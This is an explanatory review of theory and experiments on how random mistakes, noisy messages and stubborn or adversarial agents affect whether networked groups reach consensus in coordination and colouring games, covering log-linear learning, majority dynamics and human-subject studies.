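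The last column follows from a general property of log-linear learning. In the long run, the probability of a colouring is proportional to e^(β × number of agreeing links). Consensus has seven agreeing links and gridlock has six, so the group spends e^β times as long in each consensus as in each gridlock.

### Which consensus does noise favour?

When red and blue are equally good, noise helps a group reach consensus instead of gridlock, without favouring either colour. Much of the theory concerns unequal options. Wang and colleagues use a joint task in which a player who joins earns one point for each neighbour who also joins, but loses θ points for every neighbour, whether or not that neighbour joins. A player who stays out earns nothing. If θ is ¾, everyone does better when all join than when all stay out, but a player gains by joining only if more than three quarters of their neighbours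 join.

Staying out is the "risk-dominant" option here, the better choice for a player whose neighbours are evenly split. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) showed that in two-option games like this one, a group whose players keep making rare mistakes ends up at the risk-dominant equilibrium. Young and Blume reached similar conclusions in the same year.

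In a complete graph of 20 players who have all joined, five mistaken dropouts are enough to make dropping out the best response for the rest. If everyone is out, 15 players must join by mistake before joining becomes the best response. When each player errs independently 10 per cent of the time, at least five simultaneous mistakes are billions of times as likely as at least 15, so the group spends almost all its time with everyone out, even though all players would get higher payoffs if everyone joined.

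The prediction depends on mistakes being about equally common in both states. Suppose players err at a small rate ε when everyone is out, but are more careful when everyone has joined and err at rate ε⁴. The group then leaves the all-out state with probability of order ε¹⁵ and the all-joined state with probability of order ε²⁰, so the prediction reverses.

### How long is the long run?

Selection by noise matters little in practice if it takes longer than the game lasts. According to Montanari and Saberi (2018), in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models*, Ellison first stressed this point in 1993. He found that the favoured option took over very slowly on a complete graph but very quickly on a ring where players interact only with those nearby.

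In the joint task, on a ring where everyone has joined, one player who drops out by mistake loses half a point. Each neighbour then has only one joined neighbour out of two and gains by dropping out too, so the change can spread round the ring. In the complete graph of 20 players, five must drop out by mistake before others gain by doing so, and they lose 4.75, 3.75, 2.75, 1.75 and 0.75 points, or 13.75 in total. Under log-linear learning, the waiting time grows roughly as e^(β × total loss). At β = 1, that factor is 1.6 on the ring and about 940,000 in the complete graph.

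Players in the complete graph have more neighbours and so more at stake, which accounts for part of the gap. But even if each payoff is divided by the number of neighbours, the total loss still grows in proportion to the number of players on the complete graph, while on the ring it stays constant.

Montanari and Saberi extended this reasoning to any graph. They consider every order in which the players could switch to the favoured option and find the one with the lowest barrier. The time to convert the whole group depends on the part of the graph where that barrier is highest, typically a highly connected set of players with few links to everyone else. Their main results for large graphs are:

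- If players link only to others nearby, as on a grid, the barrier does not grow with the size of the group, provided one option has an advantage.
- If players have a fixed number of randomly placed links, the time grows exponentially with the size of the group, unless the advantage is large.
- On grids with some extra long links, the result depends on how long those links tend to be. If most are short, the favoured option spreads well at first but small, tightly connected pockets hold it up near the end.

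The number of links alone does not decide the speed.

These times measure how long a group may take to reach one particular consensus from the worst possible start, which could be a settled consensus on the other option. A dense group that starts from random colours usually agrees quickly on one option or the other, so slow selection does not mean that dense groups have trouble agreeing.

When the colours are equally good, agreement depends more on how easily noise can move the border between them. On a square grid with a straight border, the first player at the border to switch colour loses two matches. Its neighbours in the same row then have the same number of matches with either colour, so they can switch without losing any. A single mistake can therefore lead a whole row to switch, however large the grid is.

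### Can more links make up for less rationality?

Vasconcelos and co-authors studied how rational players need to be for the group to spend most of its time in the best consensus. For the joint task on graphs where everyone has K neighbours, Wang and colleagues proved that this share of time rises with both rationality, β, and K. They also derived a value of β that is always enough to reach a target share, though a lower value may be enough. For 14 players, θ = 0.3 and a target of 90 per cent, the derived value is 12.2 with two neighbours each, 6.1 with four and 1.9 with thirteen.

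More links help in this model partly because a player's payoff is summed over its neighbours. When many neighbours agree, a player loses more payoff by making a mistake, and under log-linear learning, larger losses make mistakes less likely.

When θ is ½, the two options are equally good and neither consensus can take up more than half of the time in the long run, so the formula for a sufficient β does not apply. Extra links still increase the total time in consensus, because a new link multiplies by e^β the long-run weight of every colouring in which its two ends agree, and they always agree in consensus. In the two triangles at β = 2, adding a link between players 2 and 5 raises the share of time in consensus from 79 to 93 per cent.

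*Rationality and connectivity in stochastic learning for networked coordination games* (Zhang and Vasconcelos, 2023) used an earlier version of the model, in which the benefit of neighbours' help is averaged over neighbours and the task gets harder as the number of neighbours grows. More links improved coordination only above a threshold of K = N/(2θ), where N is the number of players and θ is now the difficulty of the whole task. Below the threshold, numerical results suggested that more links made coordination worse.

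The reason seems to be that extra links change the task. With N = 20 and θ = 3, a player with two neighbours should join if 30 per cent of them do. This threshold rises to 45 per cent with three neighbours and 60 per cent with four. When the threshold is near 50 per cent, the two options are almost equally good, so the group still agrees, but it divides its time between the two consensuses and spends less of it in the better one.

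Zhang and Vasconcelos (2024), in *On the role of network structure in learning to coordinate*, returned to additive payoffs and showed that each added link helps on irregular graphs too. They found that a fixed number of links works best when spread evenly. The students who voted under opposed preferences did better on networks with hubs, but they only had to agree once, within one minute. The theorems describe the share of time a group spends in consensus over an unlimited period, not how quickly it reaches consensus.

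### Slightly random bots in a colouring game

The best-known experimental evidence that randomness helps people coordinate comes from *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (Shirado and Christakis, 2017). The task was the opposite of consensus, because each player had to choose a different colour from all of their neighbours.

The researchers recruited 4,000 people online for 230 sessions. Each network had 20 positions, a few of them hubs, and each player chose one of three colours. Players saw only their neighbours' colours and earned more the sooner no two neighbours anywhere in the network had the same colour, with a limit of five minutes. In most sessions, three software agents, or bots, replaced three of the people, and the other players did not know about them.

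Every 1.5 seconds, a bot chose the colour that clashed with the fewest neighbours, keeping its present colour if it could not do better. Some bots always followed this rule. Others ignored it 10 or 30 per cent of the time and picked one of the three colours at random. The researchers also varied whether the bots had the most neighbours, the fewest, or random positions. People playing without bots solved 20 of 30 games. The groups with bots solved the following numbers, out of 20 for each combination:

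| Position of the bots | No noise | 10 per cent noise | 30 per cent noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most neighbours | 12 | 17 | 10 |
| Random | 9 | 11 | 10 |
| Fewest neighbours | 10 | 13 | 14 |

Bots with 10 per cent noise in the best-connected positions cut the median solution time by 55.6 per cent, from 232.4 seconds for people alone to 103.1 seconds (p = 0.015). No other combination of noise level and position differed significantly from people alone, and in seven of the nine combinations, groups with bots solved a smaller share of games.

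The result is less certain than it appears from the headline figure because it was the only significant comparison out of nine, although an overall test also found differences among the conditions (p = 0.024). Medians from 20 sessions are also unstable. The lowest median, 70.6 seconds, came from games with bots that had 30 per cent noise and the fewest neighbours, but six of those games never finished, and the overall comparison with people alone was not significant (p = 0.285).

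The groups' behaviour gives the result some further support. Well-connected bots without noise reduced the number of clashes but prolonged those that no single player could resolve. Bots with 30 per cent noise shortened these deadlocks but created more clashes overall. Only the bots with 10 per cent noise both reduced clashes and shortened deadlocks, and they also reduced deadlocks between people who had no link to a bot. The benefit was largest on networks with few possible solutions.

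In another 20 sessions, Shirado and Christakis replaced the bots with three nodes whose colours were fixed in advance to fit a complete solution. These groups solved 18 games, and their times did not differ significantly from those of groups with the successful bots (p = 0.675). Choosing the fixed colours required knowing the whole network beforehand, whereas the bots used only local information. In a further experiment, telling players which neighbours were bots did not significantly slow the groups, but with 20 groups the experiment could have missed a moderate slowdown.

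### Does the colouring result carry over to consensus?

A colouring game that can be solved with two colours is equivalent to a consensus game. Its players divide into two sides, with links only between the sides, so swapping the names of the colours on one side turns "differ from your neighbours" into "match your neighbours". This equivalence holds for the simulations in Jones, Pauls and Fu (2021), *Random choices facilitate solutions to collective network coloring problems by artificial agents*, but not for the three-colour networks in the bot experiment.

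The paper's smallest example has two linked players, each with two other neighbours who have no further links. Recast as a consensus game, it is the two triangles without the links between players 1 and 2 and between players 5 and 6. If players start with random colours, revise in random order and always minimise clashes, they end in gridlock with probability 29/120, or about 24 per cent.

Jones and colleagues then let some players choose at random under one of two rules. Under the first, a player has a fixed probability of choosing its colour by coin toss at every turn. Under the second, only a player with an unresolved clash may do so, and a stricter version also requires that no neighbour has changed colour recently. If each player has a 15 per cent chance of being a random player, the probability of permanent gridlock falls to about 9 per cent under the first rule and 17 per cent under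 the second. The second rule is less effective here because only the two middle players ever have a clash to resolve.

On larger networks, too much randomness can prevent agreement. Suppose everyone has found the right colour but 10 per cent of choices are still random, so that 5 per cent are wrong. The chance that all 50 players in a group are right at once is about 8 per cent, even if no error spreads. With 500 players, it is practically zero. In the simulations, constant randomness helped groups of 50 when players had two neighbours on average, but no amount of it worked well for groups of 500. When players had 20 neighbours on average, it hindered groups of both sizes.

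Restricting random choices to players who seemed stuck worked much better. If almost everyone followed the strictest rule, groups nearly always succeeded, whatever their size or number of links. Jones and colleagues recommend a little randomness at every turn when only a few players can be random, as in the bot experiment. But no random rule beat plain best response in the early rounds, so players without noise may do better under a short deadline.

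### Blurred messages, lost messages and faulty nodes

Errors in what players see can help for the same reason. *Randomized Binary Consensus with Faulty Agents* (Gogolev and Marcenaro, 2014) reports simulations of networks of simple devices, or nodes. Each node starts in one of two states, and all of them have to agree on the state that more of them started in. Most networks had 99 nodes with about six neighbours each. Under the simplest rule, a node adopts the majority state among itself and its neighbours. Gogolev and Marcenaro added random amounts to the messages between nodes or deleted some of the messages.

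Moderate amounts of either noise or message loss raised the share of runs that succeeded by a deadline, which the paper calls the "convergence rate". The benefit disappeared with too much noise or too many lost messages.

Noisy messages can help a group agree on a ring where each node has six neighbours. Suppose each state is +1 or −1, and a block of +1 meets a block of −1. A +1 node at the border counts four values of +1, including its own, and three of −1, so without noise the total is +1 and the node keeps its state. If each value is off by a random amount between −1 and 1, the border node gets the majority wrong about 26 per cent of the time. The next node in has a total of +3 and errs about 2.5 per cent of the time, and nodes deeper in the block almost never err. The noise therefore moves borders without breaking up the blocks behind them, much as log-linear learning does.

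Faulty nodes were usually harmful. Nodes stuck on the initial minority state, in effect stubborn agents, did more damage than nodes that switched at random, partly because agreement on the initial minority state counted as failure. *Distributed Binary Consensus in Networks with Disturbances* (2015) likewise reports that noise and message loss may improve success while faulty nodes reduce it.

Gogolev and Marcenaro found that faulty nodes can help a group agree, a year before a University of Klagenfurt summary stated that such nodes always inhibit agreement. The exception involved a more elaborate rule, under which a node looks to its left or right depending on its own state. On a ring, a cluster of three or more randomly switching nodes raised this rule's success rate to nearly 100 per cent, because it effectively cut the ring open and stopped blocks of the wrong state from travelling round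 it. The researchers do not regard this as a reliable solution, because many runs came close to agreeing on the wrong state first.

Other simulations also suggest that a moderate amount of randomness works best. *Robustness and Efficiency of Leaderless Probabilistic Consensus Protocols within Byzantine Infrastructures* (Capossele, Mueller and Penzkofer, 2019) found that deliberately adding randomness made majority consensus between computers more robust to faulty and malicious members, and that there was a best amount for each kind of attack.

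### Gridlock, and players who are not random enough

These findings are compatible if randomness helps only when gridlock prevents agreement and the players are not already random enough to escape it. In the two triangles, players at β = 4 would agree sooner with more noise, while players at β = 1 would gain little or nothing. In dense networks that start from random colours, gridlock is rare and noise mainly causes lapses.

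The condition can also explain why slightly random bots helped in 2017 while false reports hurt in the experiment by Jones and Christakis. Both networks could trap players who always made the locally best choice. But people in the later experiment often gave way to a minority of their neighbours, so they could escape gridlock without added noise. In the colouring games without bots, by contrast, people chose a colour that increased their own clashes in only about 4 per cent of opportunities. A bot with 10 per cent noise randomly picked a new colour in about 7 per cent of its decisions, and one with 30 per cent noise did so in about 20 per cent.

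This explanation is plausible but untested. The two experiments also differed in their task and payments. The noise came from three bots in one and from most of the links in the other. Neither experiment varied how randomly the human players behaved to begin with.

The experiment by Brocas and Carrillo offers some indirect evidence on people who are trying to match. In groups of 10 and 15, the undergraduates agreed on the correct colour far more often than the high-school students. They also changed colour more, making 3.43 choices per player in failed rounds compared with 2.54. But their changes were less arbitrary and more often a response to something they had seen. When players abandoned a colour that their whole cluster had just agreed on, 69 per cent of the high-school students' moves had no support from any neighbour, compared with 51 per cent of the undergraduates' moves.

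## How do stubbornness and noise compare, and what do they do together?

In a large population where people meet at random, false reports and stubborn agents can have exactly the same effect. In the simplest model that shows this, players have no fixed links and each holds one of two colours. In each round, every player looks at three others chosen at random and takes the colour that most of them hold. Ties cannot happen because each player sees an odd number of others.

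### One equation for both

Suppose that a share x of the players hold red, and that a random colour replaces each observation with probability p. An observation is genuine with probability 1 − p, and then shows red with probability x. Otherwise it is a coin toss. The probability of seeing red is therefore

y = (1 − p)x + p/2

Now suppose that every observation is correct, but a fraction p of the population is stubborn, half on red and half on blue. Let x be the share of red among the free players. With probability 1 − p the observed player is free, and is red with probability x. Otherwise the observed player is stubborn, and is red half the time. This gives the same y. Either way, a player chooses red after seeing at least two reds out of three, so the share in the next round is

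next x = 3y² − 2y³

The equivalence also holds exactly in finite groups, as d'Amore, Clementi and Natale proved in *Phase Transition of a Non-Linear Opinion Dynamics with Noisy Interactions*. A noisy group behaves like a noiseless one with p/(1 − p) extra stubborn agents per free player, or 10 for every 90 free players at p = 0.1. The noise may favour one colour, as long as it does not depend on the true message. The stubborn agents must then hold the colours in the same proportions as the random replacements.

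### When can a majority last?

Write x as ½ + d, where d is red's lead over an even split. Putting this into the equation gives

next d = 1.5(1 − p)d − 2(1 − p)³d³

For a small lead the second term is negligible, so the lead grows only if 1.5(1 − p) is more than 1, which means p below 1/3. Above that, the population drifts back to an even split. In terms of reports that are actually wrong, the threshold is a flip probability of 1/6. Below the threshold, the lead stops growing when the majority colour's share is

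½ + ½√((1 − 3p)/(1 − p)³)

| p | Reports that are wrong | Small lead multiplies each round by | Lasting majority among free players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1.5 | 100 per cent |
| 0.1 | 5 per cent | 1.35 | 99 per cent |
| 0.2 | 10 per cent | 1.2 | 94 per cent |
| 0.3 | 15 per cent | 1.05 | 77 per cent |
| above 1/3 | more than 1 in 6 | less than 1 | none |

Moderate noise has little effect on the size of the majority but slows its growth. A small lead takes about 11 rounds to grow a hundredfold without noise, 15 rounds at p = 0.1 and 94 at p = 0.3.

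A large population with any noise never agrees completely, but a small group often does briefly. With 18 free players and one stubborn agent on each side, the free players are unanimous in about four out of five rounds once a majority has formed.

If players see correctly but pick a random colour with probability p, a majority lasts only when p is below 1/3, as with noisy signals. The majority is smaller, however, because every random pick shows directly in the players' choices. At p = 0.1 it is 94 per cent, compared with 99 per cent for noisy signals.

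### What the proofs add

An equation for shares ignores chance, which matters most when the colours are nearly level. d'Amore and Ziccardi (2021), in *Phase Transition of the 3-Majority Dynamics with Uniform Communication Noise*, proved what happens in large finite populations of n players who all update at once. When p is below 1/3, their results are:

- From any start, even an exact tie, a clear lead almost always appears within a number of rounds of order log n.
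- If one colour starts ahead by at least order √(n log n) players, that colour almost always wins. Its lead comes close to the value in the formula within order log n rounds.
- The lead then stays close to that value for a number of rounds that grows as some fixed power of n.

When p is above 1/3, even a population that starts unanimous loses its majority within order log n rounds. The lead then stays around √n players and repeatedly changes sides.

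These results confirm the thresholds, but they are a poor guide to how long a majority lasts in practice. The proof gives a fixed power so close to zero that the guaranteed duration is trivial even for a million players, though the real duration is presumably far longer.

The threshold of 1/3 is also specific to this rule. In the 2020 proof, players look at one other person at a time, become undecided if that person holds a different colour, and then adopt the next colour they see. The proof's threshold is also 1/6, but that is the chance of each of two possible wrong messages. This corresponds to p = ½ in the units used here, so those players tolerate more noise than players who look at three others.

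### Inertia protects a majority

If players look at only two others and keep their own colour unless both hold the opposite one, a small lead multiplies by 1.5 − p each round, so a majority can last up to p = ½. Simple simulations by d'Amore and Ziccardi had suggested the same figure. Without noise, this rule and the three-observation rule lead to the same average change per round. They differ under noise because players using the two-observation rule always know their own colour, so one of the three "votes" is never false.

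Mukhopadhyay, Mazumdar and Roy (2020), in *Voter and Majority Dynamics with Biased and Stubborn Agents*, studied this rule with stubborn agents on both sides. With 20 per cent of the population stubborn on each colour, p is 0.4, and players who relied on three observations of others would lose any majority. Players who count their own colour have two lasting states, with about 13 or 87 per cent of free players on red. In a simulation of 100 agents, the group stayed near one of these states for a long time, switched to the other by chance, and later switched back.

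Being slow to leave one colour is very different from never leaving it. In the same paper, players on a preferred colour skip some chances to revise. If they skip 40 per cent and players on the other colour skip none, the preferred colour wins in a large population whenever it starts with more than 37.5 per cent of players. Everyone still reaches agreement, in a time of order log n. *Undecided State Dynamics with Stubborn Agents* (2024) reports a similar result for the rule with undecided players. Its "stubborn" agents are only less likely to give up one opinion. The population still reaches full consensus, but the tipping point shifts.

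### All the stubborn agents on one side

Balanced camps largely cancel each other out. To see what happens without that balance, put all the stubborn agents on red, and let x be the share of free players on blue. The probability of seeing blue is now (1 − p)x. Blue can hold a steady share only if

2(1 − p)³x² − 3(1 − p)²x + 1 = 0

This has a real solution only if 9(1 − p) is at least 8, so p can be at most 1/9. If more than a ninth of the population is stubborn on red, the population turns red even if everyone else starts blue. In a population of 900, that takes more than 100 stubborn agents. But a blue majority can survive with almost 17 per cent of the population stubborn on red if equally many are stubborn on blue.

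The change at the threshold is abrupt, because about 84 per cent of free players stay on blue just below it. At p = 0.1, a population that starts on blue settles at 93 per cent blue, but one that starts with less than 74 per cent of free players on blue switches to red.

In *Phase Transition of the k-Majority Dynamics in Biased Communication Models*, Cruciani, Quattropani and colleagues (2020) proved the matching result for one-sided noise, where a false report always shows the same colour. Above the threshold, the noise overturns an opposing consensus in a constant number of rounds, however large the population. Below the threshold, this takes longer than any fixed power of the population size. The threshold is the same if the interference makes players choose the favoured colour directly instead of changing what they see.

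Seeing more people makes a majority more robust to both kinds of disturbance:

| Others each player looks at | Balanced stubborn agents or symmetric noise that a majority can survive | One-sided stubborn agents that a consensus can survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none |
| 3 | 33 per cent | 11 per cent |
| 5 | 47 per cent | 17 per cent |
| 11 | 63 per cent | 24 per cent |
| everyone | anything below 100 per cent | 50 per cent |

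The last row agrees with the result for the complete graph, where about half the players had to be stubborn. The figure in the row for 11 is close to the size of the minority that succeeded in the naming experiment. Inertia also helps here. Players who look at two others and count their own colour can withstand one-sided stubborn agents up to about 17 per cent of the population, instead of 11 per cent.

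### Noise makes a stubborn minority stronger

The same equation can hold both disturbances at once. Let a share s of the population be stubborn on red, and let symmetric noise replace each observation with probability p. A free player then sees blue with probability

(1 − p)(1 − s)x + p/2

The share of stubborn agents needed to overturn a blue consensus falls quickly as noise rises:

| Symmetric noise, p | Stubborn share needed |
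|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1 per cent |
| 0.1 | 7.9 per cent |
| 0.2 | 4.4 per cent |
| 0.3 | 0.8 per cent |

The noise favours neither colour, but it helps the stubborn agents because it keeps a few free players on red at any time, which adds to the red that others see. At p = 0.3 the blue majority is so weak that stubborn agents can overturn it while making up less than 1% of players. This remains a prediction of the model, because no experiment has varied both the noise and the share of stubborn agents.

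### What changes on a fixed graph

Stubbornness and noise are equivalent only when players meet at random. If players always see the same neighbours, stubborn agents affect only the people near them, while noise affects everyone.

Suppose that 20 players each follow the majority of their five fixed neighbours. One player is stubbornly red, one is stubbornly blue, and the 18 free players all start red. Each free player has at most one blue neighbour, so none ever switches. If all 20 players are free instead, and noise replaces 10 per cent of reports with random colours, at least one player in a red consensus sees a false blue majority in about 2 per cent of rounds, so the consensus eventually breaks.

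In gridlock, however, noise can end a disagreement that stubborn players would preserve. Suppose the two linked triangles hold opposite colours. If player 1 is stubborn on red and player 5 on blue, the disagreement lasts for ever. With noise at p = 0.1 instead, player 3 misreads the local majority at about 9 per cent of revisions, which can start the switches that end the gridlock.

An outsider can also choose where to put stubborn agents. Suppose two large communities of equal size have hardly any links between them. Everyone starts on blue and looks at three random members of their own community. If 10 per cent of the population is stubborn on red and evenly spread, both communities stay mostly blue. If all the stubborn agents are in one community, they make up 20 per cent of it, well above the threshold of a ninth, and that community turns red. One-sided noise at p = 0.1 would turn neither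 community red. Cruciani and colleagues' result holds for any graph on which every player has many more neighbours than the logarithm of the population size, because this kind of noise affects all players equally wherever they are.

### When some players observe better than others

So far, all free players have seen equally well. In *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination*, Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2025) found that a mixture of careful and careless observers can permanently prevent consensus, even though either kind alone would reach it.

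In their model, players from a very large population meet in random pairs, and each chooses the best response to a sample of other people's choices. Players see the sampled choices accurately, but a small sample can be unrepresentative. If everyone has the same sample size, larger than one, the population has at most one steady mixture of colours. Any small disturbance moves the population away from that mixture, so almost every starting mixture leads to consensus.

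Now suppose that a match on red pays 1.5 and a match on blue pays 1. Of the players, 55 per cent look at two others, and the remaining 45 per cent see practically everyone. Let x be the share on red:

- A player who sees two others chooses red after seeing at least one red, because one of each favours red by 1.5 to 1. This has probability x(2 − x).
- A player who sees everyone chooses red only if x is above 0.4.

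While the share of players choosing red, x, is below 0.4, only the poorly informed players choose red, and the next share is 0.55x(2 − x). The share settles at about 18 per cent, at which point about 30 per cent of random pairs fail to match. Consensus on blue cannot last, because stray reds spread among the players with small samples, but red stays below the 40 per cent at which the well-informed players would switch.

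This example works only if the payoffs are unequal. When the colours have equal payoffs and players break ties with a coin toss, samples of three or more enlarge a majority on average, while samples of one or two leave it unchanged. So no mix of these sample sizes can hold the population at a steady disagreement.

Opposed preferences make the effect much stronger. In another example, players who prefer red always meet players who prefer blue, and each earns five times as much from a match on their preferred colour as from a match on the other. Half of each group looks at one person and the other half looks at five. From almost any start, 63 per cent of players end up on their preferred colour, and about 53 per cent of pairs are mismatched.

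Even a red consensus breaks down there. If a few red-preferring players choose blue, blue-preferring players who look at five people will choose blue if they see just one of them. Blue then becomes three times as common among blue-preferring players as it was among red-preferring ones. Half of the red-preferring players copy the single person they see, so blue rises to one and a half times its original level among them, and the cycle repeats.

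Choice noise has a similar effect. Arigapudi and colleagues calculated how much noise a lasting mixture requires when a match is worth 2.5 on red and 1 on blue, using a close relative of log-linear learning. If all players were equally noisy, each colour could keep at least 10 per cent of players only if noise was high enough that 27 per cent would mistakenly choose red when practically everyone else was on blue. If 55 per cent of players were moderately noisy and the rest almost perfectly accurate, a lasting mixture was possible with only 8 per cent making that mistake. The researchers suggest an experiment that gives some subjects feedback about everyone and others feedback only about their own partner, which would test the idea directly.

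### Stubborn outsiders and players who make mistakes

Under plain best response, a single stubborn neighbour often has no effect. On a ring of ten blue players, an outsider who attaches to one player and always shows red is outvoted by that player's two blue neighbours. Under log-linear learning, players sometimes choose the worse option, and the outsider's link makes the group spend more time on red over the long run. If the colours are equally good and the outsider attaches to k players, the group spends e^(βk) times as long in consensus on red as on blue. With one link and β = 2, that is about seven times as long.

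Brown, Borowski and Marden (2017), in *Security Against Impersonation Attacks in Distributed Systems*, asked how large a payoff advantage such an outsider can overcome. Players get 1 + α for a match on blue and 1 for a match on red. Without interference, players who almost never make errors choose blue almost all the time. The adversary poses as an extra red neighbour to k players at a time. Unlike the adversaries in the experiments, it wants a consensus, but on red, the worse colour.

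The table gives the largest α that the adversary can overcome on a ring of ten:

| Players influenced at once | Same players throughout | New random players each step | Players chosen in response to play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The figures for fixed influence come from comparing the values of the two consensuses. The ring has ten links, so blue consensus is worth 10(1 + α) and red consensus is worth 10 + k, counting the adversary's links. Red wins if k is more than 10α, provided the adversary spreads its links evenly around the ring.

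With random influence, the outcome depends on how much payoff a player loses by making the first mistake. A player who leaves blue consensus gives up two matches worth 1 + α each but may gain 1 from the false neighbour, so the net loss is 1 + 2α. A player who leaves red consensus loses 2 when the false neighbour is elsewhere. After the first switch, either colour can spread without further loss, as long as the adversary happens to be in the right place or out of the way. Red therefore wins when 1 + 2α is less than 2, or α is below ½.

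Influencing more randomly chosen players speeds this up but does not change the threshold on any graph, unless the adversary reaches everyone. Brown and colleagues describe random adversaries as "all offense and no defense" because they help red spread but cannot reliably stop blue from returning. One moving link is as effective as five fixed ones on this ring. An adversary who can watch the game and choose where to move in response can do both, and needs only three links to overcome almost any advantage below 1.

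These long-run results for players who almost never make mistakes predict short-run behaviour poorly. In simulations at β = 2, the researchers measured how long a ring of ten players took to go from all blue to all red for the first time. Fixed and random influence were often hard to tell apart, though with one link and α of at least 0.4, fixed influence took at least twice as long as random influence. The adversary that responded to play was at least ten times as fast as either fixed or random influence when it had few links and blue had a large advantage.

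More links between the players make the group harder to influence. Under fixed influence, an adversary with k links can overcome an α of at most k divided by the number of links between players. On a complete graph of ten players, which has 45 links, an adversary with three links can overcome an advantage of at most about 0.07, compared with 0.3 on the ring.

An adversary may also want to reduce the players' earnings, whichever colour they choose. *The Impact of Complex and Informed Adversarial Behavior in Graphical Coordination Games* (Paarporn, Canty and colleagues, 2019) studied adversaries that could promote either colour on large rings. Being able to move helped an adversary more than knowing the network when it could influence fewer than half the players, but less when it could influence more than half. With α = 0.5, an adversary that could move but did not know the network reduced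 total earnings by a third if it could influence any positive share of players. One that could not move had to influence every player to do as much damage. If each player had two neighbours on either side instead of one, neither adversary could do any damage at this α.

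## How far do people depart from best response, and does it change the outcome?

When players earn money for each neighbour they match, they choose the best response more than nine times in ten. Their other choices can still determine whether the group reaches consensus.

The clearest evidence comes from experiments that pay players every round for matching others and offer no reward for consensus, so anyone who departs from best response gives up money in that round. In *Random Deviations Improve Micro–Macro Predictions*, Mäs and Helbing (2020) ran 13 groups of 20 students in Zurich. Each player had four neighbours and earned one point for each neighbour who chose the same colour, plus a bonus for choosing a preferred colour, which was red for half the players and blue for the other half. In each of 150 rounds, everyone chose simultaneously after seeing their neighbours' previous choices.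 Best responses to those choices made up 96 per cent of all decisions.

Lim and Neary (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, found a best-response rate of just over 92 per cent in 12 groups of 20 students in Hong Kong. The students played 200 rounds, again in two camps with opposite preferences. Each player's payoff depended on the choices of all the others, so the network was in effect a complete graph.

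Both percentages probably overstate how closely people follow best response while a group is still divided, because a long game can contain many rounds in which nearly everyone is already on one colour. In those rounds the best response is obvious and a mistake greatly reduces a player's payoff.

### Do costlier mistakes become rarer?

If players err at a uniform rate, a mistake that costs five points is as common as one that costs a single point. Under log-linear learning it is far rarer. Mäs and Helbing estimated β at 1.5 from their players' choices, which fitted the log-linear curve well. At that value, the chance of a mistake is:

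- 18 per cent if it costs one point
- 1.1 per cent if it costs three points
- 0.06 per cent if it costs five points

In *A behavioral study of “noise” in coordination games*, Mäs and Nax (2016) analysed the Zurich choices in more detail and also found that costlier deviations were rarer. Some people deviated more than others, and part of the deviation looked like trial and error. Deviations showed little sign of clustering in time or among neighbours.

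Lim and Neary reached a different conclusion about log-linear learning, which implies that players deviate more when the best response has a lower payoff and when the alternative has a higher one. The combined Hong Kong data showed the first effect but not the second, and they found no session that showed both.

This is weaker evidence against log-linear learning than it seems. On a complete graph, each extra player on red raises the payoff from red and lowers the payoff from blue by fixed amounts. Within one camp, and for a given best response, one payoff therefore determines the other exactly, and a regression cannot separate their effects. The estimates rely instead on comparisons between camps or between colours, which may differ for other reasons.

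The Hong Kong data do count against uniform error. In the second of the three games, 12 players preferred one colour, here called red, and eight preferred blue. The groups eventually settled on red. When red was the best response, the red camp deviated 1.4 per cent of the time and the blue camp 18.4 per cent. Payoffs explain part of the gap, because a member of the red camp lost 58 points by leaving a red consensus and a member of the blue camp lost only 29. If the red camp's rate reflects log-linear learning, the blue camp's should be about 11 per cent. This rough calculation treats every round as full consensus, but it suggests that some players were also holding out for their own colour. According to *Positive feedback in coordination games* (2017), Mäs and Nax likewise found significantly fewer deviations when the best response was the player's preferred option.

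The Hong Kong deviations also came in runs. Players who deviated in one round deviated again in the next about half the time, while those who played a best response deviated in the next round 3 to 4 per cent of the time. Either a few persistent holdouts or short bouts of protest by many players could produce this pattern. In exit surveys, some players said they had deviated to signal unhappiness with the current state.

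Protest made more sense in Hong Kong than in Zurich, because the Hong Kong players knew both camps' payoffs and could see how many players had chosen each colour. The Zurich players did not know the network or anyone else's payoffs. Even so, one Zurich player kept choosing a preferred colour when the other colour was the best response, and another player repeatedly broke an established consensus.

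### When a few mistakes change the outcome

In their first study, Mäs and Helbing arranged the players on a ring, with preferences alternating and each player linked to the two nearest people on either side. If everyone starts on their preferred colour, each player matches two of their four neighbours. With a one-point bonus for the preferred colour, staying earns 3 points and switching earns 2, so strict best responders never leave this gridlock.

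Two mistakes are enough to end it. If the blue players on either side of one red player both switch to red by mistake, each then has three red neighbours. Each would earn 3 from red and 2 from blue, so they stay on red. The next blue player in each direction now also has three red neighbours and switches, and the change spreads round the ring until everyone is red.

With a bonus of three points, the two players who made the mistakes would earn 3 from red and 4 from blue, so they would switch straight back. Mistakes would also be less common, because a player who left the gridlock would lose three points instead of one. At β = 1.5, this lowers the chance of a mistake from 18 per cent to about 1 per cent.

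All three groups with the small bonus quickly settled on one colour and kept it to the end. All three groups with the large bonus stayed in gridlock. Log-linear simulations predicted both results, while strict best response predicted gridlock in both cases. Mäs and Helbing estimated β from the same experiments, so the predictions were not made in advance, but they also held for other values of β.

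Mistakes had large effects in Hong Kong too. In the first game, all four groups started within a few players of a split in which each camp held its own colour. Players who always chose their best response would have stayed there permanently. Across the three games, the real groups moved from one stable state's basin of attraction to another's between 5 and 27 times per session.

### Departures that random error does not capture

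In their second study, Mäs and Helbing linked each player only to people with the opposite preference. If everyone starts on their own preferred colour, nobody matches anyone, so all best responders switch at the same time, again match nobody, and keep swapping for ever. With the small bonus, log-linear simulations also predicted swapping for all 150 rounds, because a player who stops appears to give up at least three points.

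The three groups with the small bonus instead agreed quickly. The four groups with the large bonus also swapped only briefly and agreed sooner than the simulations predicted, although one agreement later broke down. Mäs and Helbing had expected people to escape the swapping, because best response assumes that neighbours will repeat their last choice, and players could see that this was false.

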